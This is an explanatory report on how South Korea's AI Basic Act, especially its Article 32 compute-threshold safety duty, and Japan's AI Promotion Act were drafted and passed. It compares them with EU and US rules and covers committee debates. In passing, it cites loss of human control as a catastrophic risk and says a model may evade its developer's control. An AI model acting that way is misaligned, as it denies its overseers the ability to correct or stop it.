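# Frontier AI safety in the making of South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

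## What frontier AI safety and a basic act mean

South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act are each country's first general statute on artificial intelligence. South Korea's National Assembly passed its Act on 26 December 2024, and Japan's Diet passed its own on 28 May 2025. Both laws create a national AI plan and a central body to steer policy, and both give more space to promoting the industry than to controlling it. They differ most on the largest AI models. Article 32 of the South Korean Act places safety duties on companies whose AI systems took at least a set amount of computation to train. The Japanese Act has no such provision. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, a commentary from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the law has no risk classes or penalties, and that its one direct obligation on businesses is to make reasonable efforts to cooperate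 with government measures.

### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The worry about them is catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, for example through AI-assisted weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give two reasons to expect the danger to grow with capability. First, many skills, such as automated hacking, are dual-use. Second, people rely on better models more heavily and in more places, so a failure can do more harm.

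Governments took up frontier AI safety at two summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that governments needed to work together on the risks of frontier AI (UK Government, 2023). The next day, leaders including those of Japan and South Korea backed joint work by governments and developers on testing the next generation of models (UK Government, 2023). According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the Seoul summit of May 2024 added voluntary commitments by companies and cooperation among public institutions. Neither summit obliged anyone to pass a law, although the Seoul law professor Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes Article 32 as in line with both declarations.

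A statute also needs a test for which models count. Regulators have increasingly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The figure is a running total and has to be kept apart from the speed of a chip, which engineers give in operations per second. Heim and Koessler offer a worked case: an Nvidia A100 processor has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so one week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. On that arithmetic, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would keep about 53,000 such chips busy for a week. (Real runs need more, because chips never reach their rated speed for long.)

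A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies extra duties. Heim and Koessler think it is the best filter available at present, mostly for practical reasons. Scaling laws are regular relations that researchers have found between a model's training compute and how well it predicts held-out data, and better prediction tends to bring more capability. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities. An outsider such as a cloud provider can check the amount without learning trade secrets. A high threshold also exempts small firms, which can't afford that much compute.

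The same authors acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because some very large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given level of ability requires, and refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The authors recommend using the threshold to decide which models regulators should look at, and closer evaluation to decide what a developer has to fix. That seems right, but it puts much of the burden on the evaluators.

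### Regulation by use and regulation by capability

A legislature can sort AI systems by what people use them for or by how powerful they are. Regulation by use starts from settings in which a wrong output hurts someone. South Korea's Act has a class of this kind, high-impact AI. In the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the definition runs through ten areas, from energy supply and drinking water to student assessment, and a presidential decree can add more. One of the ten covers judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, with "employment and loan assessments" as the examples. A program that screens loan applicants for a bank can therefore be high-impact AI even if it is a small model that one engineer trained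 in an afternoon. (A government guideline of January 2026 has since narrowed this entry to certain kinds of loan review, as Park notes.)

Regulation by capability applies regardless of how a model is used. Park cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, though he warns that such figures are speculative. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the model is far above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, whether customers use it for legal research or for writing poems. One product can also meet both the use test and the capability test. If a bank built its loan screening on GPT-4.5, the screening would qualify because of its use, and the underlying model because of its training compute.

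The two approaches miss different risks. A list of sensitive uses protects the loan applicant but does little about a general model that helps an attacker take down a power grid, since the attacker does not supply energy and is not on the list. A compute threshold might cover that model but would miss the bank's small and possibly biased one. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged this difficulty before the Bletchley summit. It focused on frontier AI but still considered narrow systems, on the ground that nobody can know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems will be.

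One argument against putting either kind of rule into a single law for the whole economy comes from Park, who advised South Korea's science ministry against following the EU's model in 2021. He argues that most harms from AI are hard to separate from the older harms of each field, so a general AI law tends to duplicate what banking or medical regulators already require. This objection is strong for the loan screener but much weaker for a frontier model, which belongs to no single sector and so has no regulator already in charge of it. Park himself recommends that legislators keep rules for the underlying AI systems separate from rules for the products and services that companies build on them.

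### The European and American thresholds

When South Korean legislators were merging their bills in late 2024, they could look at two foreign thresholds. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

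American rules had a threshold ten times higher and required less of developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company had to tell the government about any current or planned training run above that threshold and report how it was protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. It also had to share the results of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and describe what it had done about them. These were mainly reporting requirements, and the company had no general duty to reduce the risk.

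Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, in about 20 months. Any fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year unless someone raises it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU Act allows updates to its threshold but has no formula for them. He adds that officials on both sides of the Atlantic have relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

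Even the choice of which compute to count is disputed. A recital in the EU Act's explanatory preamble would include compute from every stage that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Their argument depends on fine-tuning compute staying small relative to that run, and it was usually about 1% when they wrote in 2024. They also thought measuring it each time was impractical because developers fine-tune so often.

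The foreign precedents changed while the two Asian laws were in progress. When South Korea's National Assembly voted, the US and EU compute thresholds both still stood. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and with it the US threshold, on 20 January 2025. South Korea promulgated its Act the next day with the compute provision included. When Japan's Diet voted in May, only the EU threshold remained. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, as Prabhakar and colleagues record, so neither parliament could see how they worked in practice before voting.

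### The basic act as a legal form

"Basic act" translates the Korean *gibonbeop* (기본법) and the Japanese *kihonhō* (基本法), which are the same word in two scripts. CSET's translators write "framework act", following a South Korean guideline for legal translation, so the South Korean law is also called the AI Framework Act. FPF prefers "fundamental law" for the Japanese form. In both countries, a basic act is a statute that sets principles for a policy field, requires the government to draw up a plan, creates institutions to carry it out, and leaves most of the detail to later rules.

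Japan's AI law has the form of a basic act, though its title doesn't include the word "basic". The Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025) has 28 articles. Ten contain the purpose, definitions, principles and general responsibilities, seven list basic measures, one provides for an AI Basic Plan, and the last ten set up an AI Strategy Headquarters. Article 1 ties the law to two older basic acts, one on science, technology and innovation from 1995 and one on the digital society from 2021. The law contains few rules on companies, which is normal for a basic act.

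South Korea's Act begins in much the same way. The table of contents published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT, 2026), which sponsors and enforces the law, lists a master plan in Article 6, a presidential council in Article 7, an AI safety institute in Article 12, and a long chapter on support for research, start-ups, skilled workers and data centres. The Act then goes further than Japan's. Articles 31 to 36 set duties for businesses, and Article 43 provides for administrative fines. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank critical of the duties, fairly describes the Act as a strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework in a single statute.

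The basic act form leaves much of the detail of frontier AI rules to be decided later. Article 32 of South Korea's act refers to a compute threshold but leaves the number to the enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in the details of a statute. The minister then decides how companies are to carry out the duties and report on them. The National Assembly could therefore vote for a compute rule without settling whether it would cover fifty models or none. In Japan, these details are left to the Basic Plan and government guidelines, which FPF expects could introduce a wide range of further initiatives.

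### Two routes to a law

South Korea's constitution lets both members of the National Assembly and the executive propose bills. Ministries often have members file their bills, Park explains, because members' bills don't need the advance public notice and regulatory impact assessment that government bills do. He cites an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6% of the country's primary laws. A member's name on a bill is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it. MSIT had one of its agencies draft AI legislation before members introduced their bills in the previous Assembly.

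Assembly members often file rival bills on the same subject. The standing committee in charge, which for AI is the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, reviews them together and writes a committee alternative, a single bill that replaces them all. The alternative goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks bills from other committees for legal form and consistency, and then to the full Assembly. Nineteen AI bills went through this process in 2024. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), counts five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors on both sides. The science committee merged them on 26 November, and the judiciary committee approved the text on 17 December. The full Assembly voted on 26 December, and Andrews's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the tally as 260 of 264 lawmakers in favour. Such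 a lopsided vote reveals very little about what lawmakers thought of Article 32, and the choices that matter are in the members' bills and the committee's review of them.

Japan's bill came from the Cabinet, so the government had settled its aims, definitions and institutions before the Diet received the text. The purpose clause in the outline of the bill, Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案要綱*, matches Article 1 of the enacted law almost word for word. In each house the bill went to the Cabinet Committee, a standing committee of Diet members that deals with the Cabinet Office's business. Ministers attend to answer its questions. Such a committee can hear outside experts, amend a bill before voting on it, and adopt a supplementary resolution, which is a non-binding statement that tells the government how to apply the law. After the full house votes, the other house goes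 through the same steps.

A South Korean committee could draw on nineteen texts when writing its own bill, and could keep or drop a compute rule. Japanese legislators had only one text, and those who wanted more on frontier AI could propose an amendment, which a government majority could vote down, or press ministers for commitments on the record and put their concerns into a resolution.

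## South Korea's bills and committee review, 2023 to November 2024

Members of the science committee in the 2020–2024 Assembly had already merged seven AI bills into one in February 2023. ChatGPT had been public for less than three months, and the United States would not set its compute threshold for another eight. The merged bill classified AI by use, with a list of "high-risk domains".

### "Permit first, regulate later"

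The most disputed clause in that bill set out a principle called "permit first, regulate later", under which companies could develop and release new AI products freely and the government would step in only after problems appeared. Civil-society groups campaigned against it. Four of them wrote in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a joint opinion on the AI bills, that lawmakers had removed the clause during the previous Assembly because of such objections. The four are the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy.

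The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, gave its opinion on the bill in July 2023. The four groups later wrote, without giving a date, that the Commission had asked for firms using high-risk AI to assess its effects on human rights, and for the law to spell out people's rights and how they could get redress. Both requests concern people affected by AI decisions, such as rejected job applicants, and neither depends on how powerful the underlying model is.

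Kim Yun-myung, a legal scholar at Chonnam National University, also criticized "permit first", but from the standpoint of business interests. In *Regulatory Governance for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that a company which launches a product before any rules exist cannot predict which rules will follow, and may lose a very large investment if a strict one arrives later. Kim would have regulators commit to rules in advance and publish clear criteria. He would also require a minimum level of safety before a new technology goes on sale, and adjust that level as the technology develops. This is a good argument where regulators know enough to write the criteria. "Permit first" is harder to defend for frontier models, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them, so a later rule may come too late.

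The 2023 bill never reached a vote in the full Assembly. South Korean bills expire with the Assembly's four-year term, and this one lapsed in May 2024.

### What most of the new bills had in common

Members of the new Assembly began filing AI bills almost immediately. The four groups compared eleven in their opinion of 31 October 2024. Kim Yun-myung counted fifteen when writing his paper, and by late November the committee had nineteen to merge. Of the eight filed too late for the groups' comparison, six had single sponsors, according to Shin & Kim's list, and Jo Seung-rae of the opposition and Lee In-seon of the governing party sponsored the other two together. The following account of the bills' contents therefore covers the first eleven unless otherwise noted.

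Most of the eleven bills were closely similar. Nine used the term "high-risk domain AI", and eight of those defined it in much the same way. The bill from Jeong Jeom-sik of the governing party is typical. It lists energy and drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, transport, and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for a service. It also lets the president add more fields by decree. A general-purpose chatbot would count as high-risk only if someone used it in one of those fields.

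The duties were also similar from bill to bill. Article 28 of Jeong's bill required a company in a high-risk domain to run a risk management plan, document what it had done, protect users, and keep a human in charge of the system. The company also had to be able to explain the system's outputs, the main criteria behind them and the outline of its training data, as far as was technically possible. The groups asked who would be responsible if a company used an AI system that nobody could explain for an important decision. A government-wide AI committee could add requirements.

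None of the eleven bills set a penalty for ignoring these duties, including risk assessment, though two, from Bae Jun-young and Lee Hoon-ki, did penalise misuse of the name "AI Policy Centre". Three others let the science minister recommend that a company comply. Certification did little to make up for the lack of penalties. In most of the bills, though not in Hwang Hee's, it was a voluntary private activity that the ministry would only support. Kim Yun-myung doubted that such schemes would make AI safer, since they had no concrete safety standard and no liability for unsafe products.

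Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, writes that South Korea, like Canada and Brazil, modelled its AI bill on the EU AI Act. The Korean bills resemble the EU law in structure, with a list of sensitive uses and duties attached to them, but much less in enforcement. The EU law bans some practices and backs the bans with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, while most of the Korean bills had neither bans nor fines for the companies they were meant to regulate.

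### What the bills offered on powerful models

Six of the eleven bills required companies to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) and to label its output. Labels help against deception but don't prevent a model from assisting with a cyberattack. Five bills, shown below, had other provisions that might have mattered for a powerful or dangerous system. The last column gives the objection the four groups raised.

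| Sponsor | Provision | What it applied to | The groups' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Woo-young | Report training data, safety evaluation results and cybersecurity measures | High-risk general-purpose foundation models | No transparency duty when such a model generates content |
| Jeong Jeom-sik | Ensure safety | Generative AI | Should extend to all general-purpose AI |
| Jo In-cheol | Emergency-stop function | AI products | Belongs among the duties for high-risk AI |
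| Kwon Chil-seung | Prohibition, with penalties | Types of AI to be named by decree | The statute should name them, and the exceptions are too wide |
| Hwang Hee | Assess dangers to life and bodily safety, keep records, strengthen cybersecurity during development | High-risk AI, defined by use | Unclear whether users' rights cover everyone affected |

Kim Woo-young's bill came closest to regulation by capability. It was the only one of the eleven to define a general-purpose foundation model, the kind of large model that other companies build products on. It also distinguished most clearly between the "provider" who develops an AI product and the "operator" who uses it in a business. This distinction matters for frontier AI because a bank that rents access to a large model can't inspect its training data or test it for dangerous abilities, but the developer can. Developers of high-risk foundation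 models would have had to report on three matters relevant to a safety regulator. As the groups describe it, however, the bill did not require developers to reduce the risks that their own evaluations found.

The same bill, which had the most specific provision on foundation models, also brought back the best-known deregulatory clause, "permit first, regulate later", in its Article 14. Kim Sung-won's bill had the same principle in Article 11, and the groups opposed both. The two kinds of provision can fit together, because a government that lets companies release first has more reason to ask what they are releasing. American rules at the time worked roughly this way.

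Jeong's bill went beyond reporting and required companies to ensure safety, but only for generative AI. The groups welcomed this duty and asked lawmakers to extend it. They pointed out that general-purpose models would probably also make predictions and decisions, which a duty tied to generating content might not cover. The duty's reach would depend largely on how a regulator interpreted "generative". A language model that operates a laboratory robot or searches a network for weaknesses does so by producing text, so a regulator might cover it under a broad reading but would not under a narrow one.

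The other provisions had less to do with frontier AI than their names suggest. Jo's emergency-stop clause concerned AI products, although its name suggests a response to loss of control. Kim Yun-myung thought that faults in an AI system itself also called for a built-in forced shutdown or other emergency measure. A stop button suits a robot or a vehicle better than a model in a data centre that thousands of products are calling at once, because somebody would first have to decide who has the authority to press it. Kwon's prohibition was in principle the strongest tool in any of the eleven bills. What it banned would have depended entirely on a decree, so on paper a government could have used it against a dangerous model. However, the examples the groups drew from EU law were all harmful uses rather than dangerous capabilities: social scoring, facial-recognition databases scraped from the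 internet, real-time biometric identification and predictive policing.

Only Jeong's bill and one by Ahn Cheol-soo, also of the governing party, provided for an AI safety institute. The four groups supported the idea, although they disagreed with Jeong's bill on many other points.

### The hearing and the case for minimal rules

The science committee held its first public hearing on the new bills in September 2024. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), it was the first significant discussion of AI legislation since the new Assembly had convened, and the experts debated whether a law should put promotion or regulation first. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, LG's AI laboratory, suggested a minimal set of standards. LG develops large models, so a rule on powerful models might one day apply to it.

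The Assembly's minutes and the committee's review report, which were not consulted here, would show whether any witness raised loss of control, weapons, training compute or AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will match or pass human abilities). The absence of these subjects from a short newspaper story does not show that nobody raised them.

MSIT, the ministry that would run the law, also wanted to keep regulation to a minimum because South Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI, according to the four groups. The ministry said that penalties needed a social consensus. The groups found this answer empty and asked whether the other provisions did not need one too. They also suggested that the bills lacked penalties because the duties were so vague that it would have been hard to punish anyone for breaking them, and that the remedy was to write more precise duties. This account comes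 from the ministry's opponents, who gave its position on regulation a single sentence, and the ministry may well have argued its case more fully elsewhere.

Academic lawyers gave other reasons not to regulate models. Kim Yun-myung wanted clear and binding rules for AI, but he saw large language models as a base technology and thought the law should regulate the services and business models built on them, not the models themselves. He argued that regulating the technology could discourage investment and would treat a neutral tool as inherently harmful. His example was the algorithm behind many deepfakes, which researchers designed to generate data of all kinds. He argued that the harm comes from the people who use it to make deepfakes, so rules should address that use.

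Park reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He proposed dividing the life of an AI system into two phases, training and deployment for a particular task, and setting separate objectives for each kind of task, such as safety for autonomous machines and fairness for systems that allocate jobs or loans. Such a law would not need to define a foundation model. On frontier AI, he noted that Britain was leading an approach in which each country's AI safety institute evaluates the most capable models against common standards. He thought his scheme suited that approach, with each institute recognising the others' results.

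The disagreement with Kim Woo-young's bill is about where the danger arises. If it arises from misuse, rules on services and users can address it, and a rule on the model adds burden for little benefit. But rules on services and users are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Someone who steals a model's weights never signs up for a regulated service, and a model may evade its developer's control before any product exists. Dangerous abilities are also easiest to find while one company still holds the model, because afterwards every firm that builds on it would have to look for them separately. Park's reliance on safety institutes partly answers this objection, but it doesn't settle what happens when a developer declines testing.

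Kim Yun-myung's paper also suggests how lawyers in South Korea understood "AI safety" in 2024. He knew the frontier agenda, since he opens with the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but he develops a concept closer to product safety. In his account, AI is safe when it works as intended and any remaining defects stay manageable. He extends the idea to biased results, unemployment and inequality. He writes that AI does not currently seem to have anything like a will or to make its own decisions, because people still start and instruct it. Readers who share that view will not see loss of control as a pressing reason to legislate.

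### What the civil-society groups asked for

The groups' opinion of 31 October was their second on the new bills. The first, on 1 July, had dealt mainly with Jeong's bill. In the second, they compared eleven bills article by article and argued from the comparison that nearly all of them leaned towards promoting the industry.

They wanted two things for powerful models. The first was transparency duties whenever a general-purpose model generates content, which most of the bills already included in some form. The second was a safety duty on companies whose general-purpose AI poses a large social risk, which they specified in brackets as AI "above a certain standard". They did not say what the standard should measure. Compute was an obvious candidate, since they cited the EU AI Act and the American executive order as laws that already required adversarial testing and state oversight for such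 high-risk models. Their wording would also have allowed a standard based on the number of users or on test results.

The groups based the request mainly on the argument that general-purpose models would spread into many kinds of decision, not on the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted developers to publish an outline of their training data and explain how they had dealt with copyright and personal data, because otherwise people whose rights had been infringed could not respond. As examples of harms already happening, they cited a bank that they say dismissed 240 call-centre staff after introducing an AI service in December 2023, and a worker crushed to death in November 2023 by an industrial robot that misidentified him as a box. They mentioned weapons once, in a list of uses missing from the high-risk category, among them AI that armed forces or intelligence agencies use for espionage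 and for operating weapons. The opinion does not discuss loss of control or AI timelines, and its reasons for wanting a rule for powerful models owe little to the debate at Bletchley.

All the bills assumed that MSIT would be the responsible ministry. The groups wanted an independent supervisor instead, because in their view MSIT had concentrated on industrial growth and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights. They also asked for more precise duties on developers, including technical documents and logs that would let investigators trace the cause of an accident, with penalties for breaches. They argued that there was no need to rush through a bill that would do little about high-risk AI, because an older framework act already provided the legal basis for promoting new technologies.

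The groups had named education as a field missing from the list of high-risk uses, and none of the eleven bills covered it. The enacted list includes student assessment, which partly meets their request. The addition may have come from a later bill, so it cannot be clearly credited to the groups, but it shows that the text was still changing after October.

### The November merger and the compute clause

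The last bills were filed in the second half of November. Shin & Kim's weekly legislative bulletin (2024) records three AI bills between 18 and 20 November. On 18 November, Jung Hee-yong filed a bill that was largely about industrial policy, complaining that the government had no control tower for AI. Jo Seung-rae and Lee In-seon filed a bill on "AI safety and trust" the same day. Its stated purpose was to build rules for AI that might seriously affect people's health, safety, rights or duties. Sung Il-jong filed the third bill on 20 November. Its explanatory note mentions the arrival of general-purpose AI as a reason to expect great changes in human life, not as a hazard. Shin & Kim's list of the nineteen bills that the committee merged does not include Sung's.

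By 22 November, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* was reporting that the stalemate had ended and that the governing and opposition parties were more likely to agree. The full committee approved its alternative four days later. The vote was unanimous, according to *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a notice from Yulchon, another Seoul law firm. The alternative had been negotiated earlier, in the subcommittee that revises bills before they reach the full committee. The notice does not give the subcommittee's vote.

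The provision that became Article 32 was added at some point in this process. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems above a compute threshold and report the results to the minister. Nobody has yet shown publicly which document the compute test came from. The groups' comparison of the first eleven bills does not mention training compute, and neither do the bulletin's summaries of the three November bills, but a one-line summary could easily have left out a compute test that was in a bill.

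Jeong's bill is the most likely source of the duty itself. The Act's Korean title is the title of his bill with the word for "basic" added, which suggests that the committee's drafters started from his text. His was also the only one of the eleven bills to attach a general safety duty to a type of AI technology rather than a field of use. To turn that duty into Article 32, a drafter would have had to replace "generative AI" with a compute threshold. That change is close to the groups' request of 31 October to widen the duty to general-purpose AI and limit it to models above a certain standard.

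Kim Woo-young's bill may have contributed the reporting element, since it already required developers to hand over the results of their safety evaluations. The Jo and Lee bill is a plausible source for the compute rule. Two members from opposing parties filed it, on the subject of safety, eight days before the committee voted, so it would have been a natural place to record a compromise. However, its published summary is about effects on people's health and rights, which seems closer to the Act's high-impact class than to its compute rule. Most of the earlier bills had called the high-impact class "high-risk domain AI", so that name also changed late.

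The committee may also have written the compute test itself, since it could add to what members had proposed. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that the alternative contained an added clause on fact-finding investigations by the ministry, which met objections in the judiciary committee. A ministry official or committee lawyer looking for a threshold in November 2024 could have copied either of two foreign ones. The best guess so far is that the duty came from Jeong's bill and the trigger from abroad, but this is unconfirmed. The full texts of the nineteen bills would show whether any member had proposed a compute test, and the subcommittee's minutes might show who argued for it.

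One report from the day of the vote seems to suggest the opposite. *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (Yoo, 2024), published by the regulatory news service MLex early that afternoon in Seoul, said that high-performance foundation models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, were expected to fall outside the law's scope. The basis for this was thin, since the report attributes the expectation only to what "MLex understands", without naming a lawmaker, an official or a document, and notes in the same paragraph that specific details had not been disclosed.

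The forecast was wrong about the text, because a law with a compute threshold covers the largest models. It could still have been right about the law's effect, because the committee had left the threshold to a decree, and someone familiar with the talks might have expected it to be set too high for any existing model to reach. Yoo's source might also have been thinking only of the high-impact class, which includes a general chatbot only when someone uses it in a listed field.

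## The South Korean Act as passed in December 2024

The merged bill went through its last two stages during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December, a week after the science committee had approved the text, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Park cites a newspaper report of 11 December in which the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, urged the Assembly to pass the bill quickly for the country's sake. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December.

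### The Judiciary Committee on 17 December

The committee's members questioned the bill's substance as well as its legal form. According to The Asia Business Daily, they agreed that it should pass promptly but disagreed about copyright, the bill's scope and the ministry's power to investigate companies.

The argument over scope concerned Article 4(2), which exempts AI for defence or national security purposes and leaves the definition of qualifying systems to a presidential decree. Kim Yong-min, of the opposition Democratic Party, objected that "defining it by Presidential Decree means broadly excluding everything". He pointed to the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the martial-law episode two weeks earlier, and asked whether the exemption would allow AI to be used in the same way. He also suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI. Yoo replied that the law should go ahead as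 a basic act, and that any rules the military needed could come in a separate law.

Kim Yong-min probably read the exemption too broadly. The Korean text limits it to AI developed and used only for defence or national security, so a commercial model that the army also buys stays under the Act. A frontier model that the military built only for its own use could be exempt from Article 32, however much compute it took. His point about who decides what is exempt was stronger, because the executive writes the decree and he was speaking two weeks after a president had sent soldiers to the Assembly. Yoo's answer did not commit the government to a defence bill or a date for one.

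Park Jun-tae, of the governing People Power Party, objected on procedural grounds to Article 40, which lets the ministry open a fact-finding investigation into a suspected breach. He said that the committee alternative contained investigation provisions absent from existing law, and that adding content missing from the original bills was bad practice. Article 40 is the only route in the Act to an order against a developer who breaks Article 32, so deleting it would have left the frontier duty without enforcement.

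The copyright dispute was mostly between ministries. Jeong Hyang-mi, who ran the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked for a new paragraph in Article 31 requiring companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party member, called this unacceptable and unnecessary, since special provisions in other laws already take precedence over the Act. Yoo said that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had settled the question that morning and that Jeong had bypassed the proper hierarchy. The bill went ahead without the paragraph.

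The committee's chairman agreed with the minister. Park, the law professor, quotes minutes in which the chairman said that the Assembly should pass the bill first and repair any unfinished parts by amendment. This is a normal way to treat a basic act, although a promise to amend it later is more reliable when someone has a duty to do so.

### Whether lawmakers discussed frontier AI

The Asia Business Daily's account of the committee includes no exchange about Article 32, training compute or the most capable models. Kim Yong-min's question came closest, because he was worried about a government acting unlawfully and using AI to do it, but tracking phones doesn't require a frontier model. A short news report can easily leave out a question, so this is only weak evidence that nobody raised these subjects.

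The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December, with 260 of 264 lawmakers in favour. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer quoted by Andrews, said that most debate in this Assembly had been about which public body would enforce the law and how far regulation should extend. The legal scholar Park cites five pages of minutes from the plenary sitting, which is enough for an introduction and a vote but probably not for much debate on individual clauses of a 43-article law.

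Three summaries of the Act published within weeks of its passage also did not present systems above a compute threshold as a separate class. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the day of the vote named high-impact AI and generative AI as the objects of regulation, and listed Article 32 among the duties under that heading. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) named the same two types, although its table of duties has a row for "large-scale AI systems". *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, by the Gachon University law professor Choi, also named these two types.

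The science committee had settled the text of Article 32 before martial law, so the crisis can't explain what the article contains, though it may explain why lawmakers spent little time on the bill in December. The compute rule most likely passed because hardly anyone was arguing about it. Lawmakers did not weigh frontier safety against industrial growth and choose a weak rule, at least not in the last month or in any exchange that these accounts record.

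### Article 32, step by step

Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute is at or above a level set by presidential decree, which the government later put at 10^26 FLOP. The statute sets no other test, so a system's number of users, purpose and results in safety evaluations do not affect whether the article covers it.

The test counts only compute that a developer has already used. A company can therefore cross the threshold in the middle of a training run, and it has no duty to tell anyone in advance that it plans to. The American executive order had required notice of planned runs, which let officials ask questions before a model existed.

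The duty falls on an "AI business operator". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that this term covers both companies that develop and provide AI and companies that offer products built on someone else's AI. Like Kim Woo-young's bill, the Act defines the two separately, but its duties do not distinguish between them. Under the Act's text alone, both the company that trained a large model and a bank that rents it might have to reduce the model's risks. Park notes that the ministry's later rules gave the Article 32 duty only to developers.

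A covered company has two things to do under the first paragraph:

- It must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI life cycle.
- It must set up a risk management system to monitor AI-related safety accidents and respond to them.

"Mitigate" is the most important word in Article 32 because it obliges the developer to reduce risk, whereas the American order and Kim Woo-young's bill mainly called for reports. The Act does not specify how much the developer must reduce the risk or what level of remaining risk is acceptable. The phrase "throughout the life cycle" also covers the period before release, so a company can't wait for customers to complain before it starts looking for risks.

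The company must have a system to watch for accidents and respond to them in case its tests miss something. Article 32 does not separately require it to report each accident to the government as it happens, whereas the EU requires such reports for serious incidents involving the largest models.

The second paragraph requires the company to submit the results of these measures to the minister. Article 4(1) extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the market or users in South Korea. A foreign company that meets a separate threshold must appoint a representative in South Korea, whose tasks, according to Shin & Kim, include submitting these results.

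The third paragraph leaves it to the minister to decide how companies are to carry out the measures and what their submissions should look like. A commentary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, expressed hope that the minister would draw on the international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. Both cover how an organisation manages AI risk, but neither specifies which abilities are too dangerous to release. In August 2026 the notice setting out these details was still a draft, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade body for software companies, was commenting on it and asking the ministry to postpone it.

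ITIF criticises the Act's regulatory mandates as blunt. That description fits the compute threshold, but not what a covered company must achieve, which the article leaves so open that even a careless developer could claim to have complied.

### How the duties on high-impact AI differ

Most of the Act's obligations are not about large models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) points out that the majority apply to high-impact AI. The main article is Article 34. A company that provides high-impact AI, or builds it into a product, must:

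- run a risk management plan;
- have a plan for explaining the system's results, including an overview of its training data;
- protect users;
- keep the system under human supervision;
- document what it has done for safety and reliability;
- carry out anything else that the national AI committee decides.

This list closely follows Jeong Jeom-sik's bill and is more specific than Article 32. A regulator can check whether a hospital has named someone to supervise a diagnostic system much more easily than whether a developer has found every dangerous ability of a general model. Article 32 is stricter in one respect, because it requires the developer to send its results to the minister, while Article 34 requires the company to keep records.

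Companies also enter the two classes differently. Under Article 33, a company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact and may ask the minister to confirm its decision. This takes judgement, and two lenders could disagree over whether a loan model significantly affects people's rights. Comparing a FLOP count with a threshold does not require that kind of judgement, but only the developer has the exact count.

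Park mainly objects that Article 34 protects the wrong people. It imposes duties toward "users", but someone whom a system rejects for a loan may never have used that system. The Act deals with other affected people mainly through the impact assessment in Article 35, which companies only have to make an effort to carry out. Article 32 doesn't specify whom the developer should protect. This vagueness helps with catastrophic risk, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a water system may not be customers of the company that trained the model.

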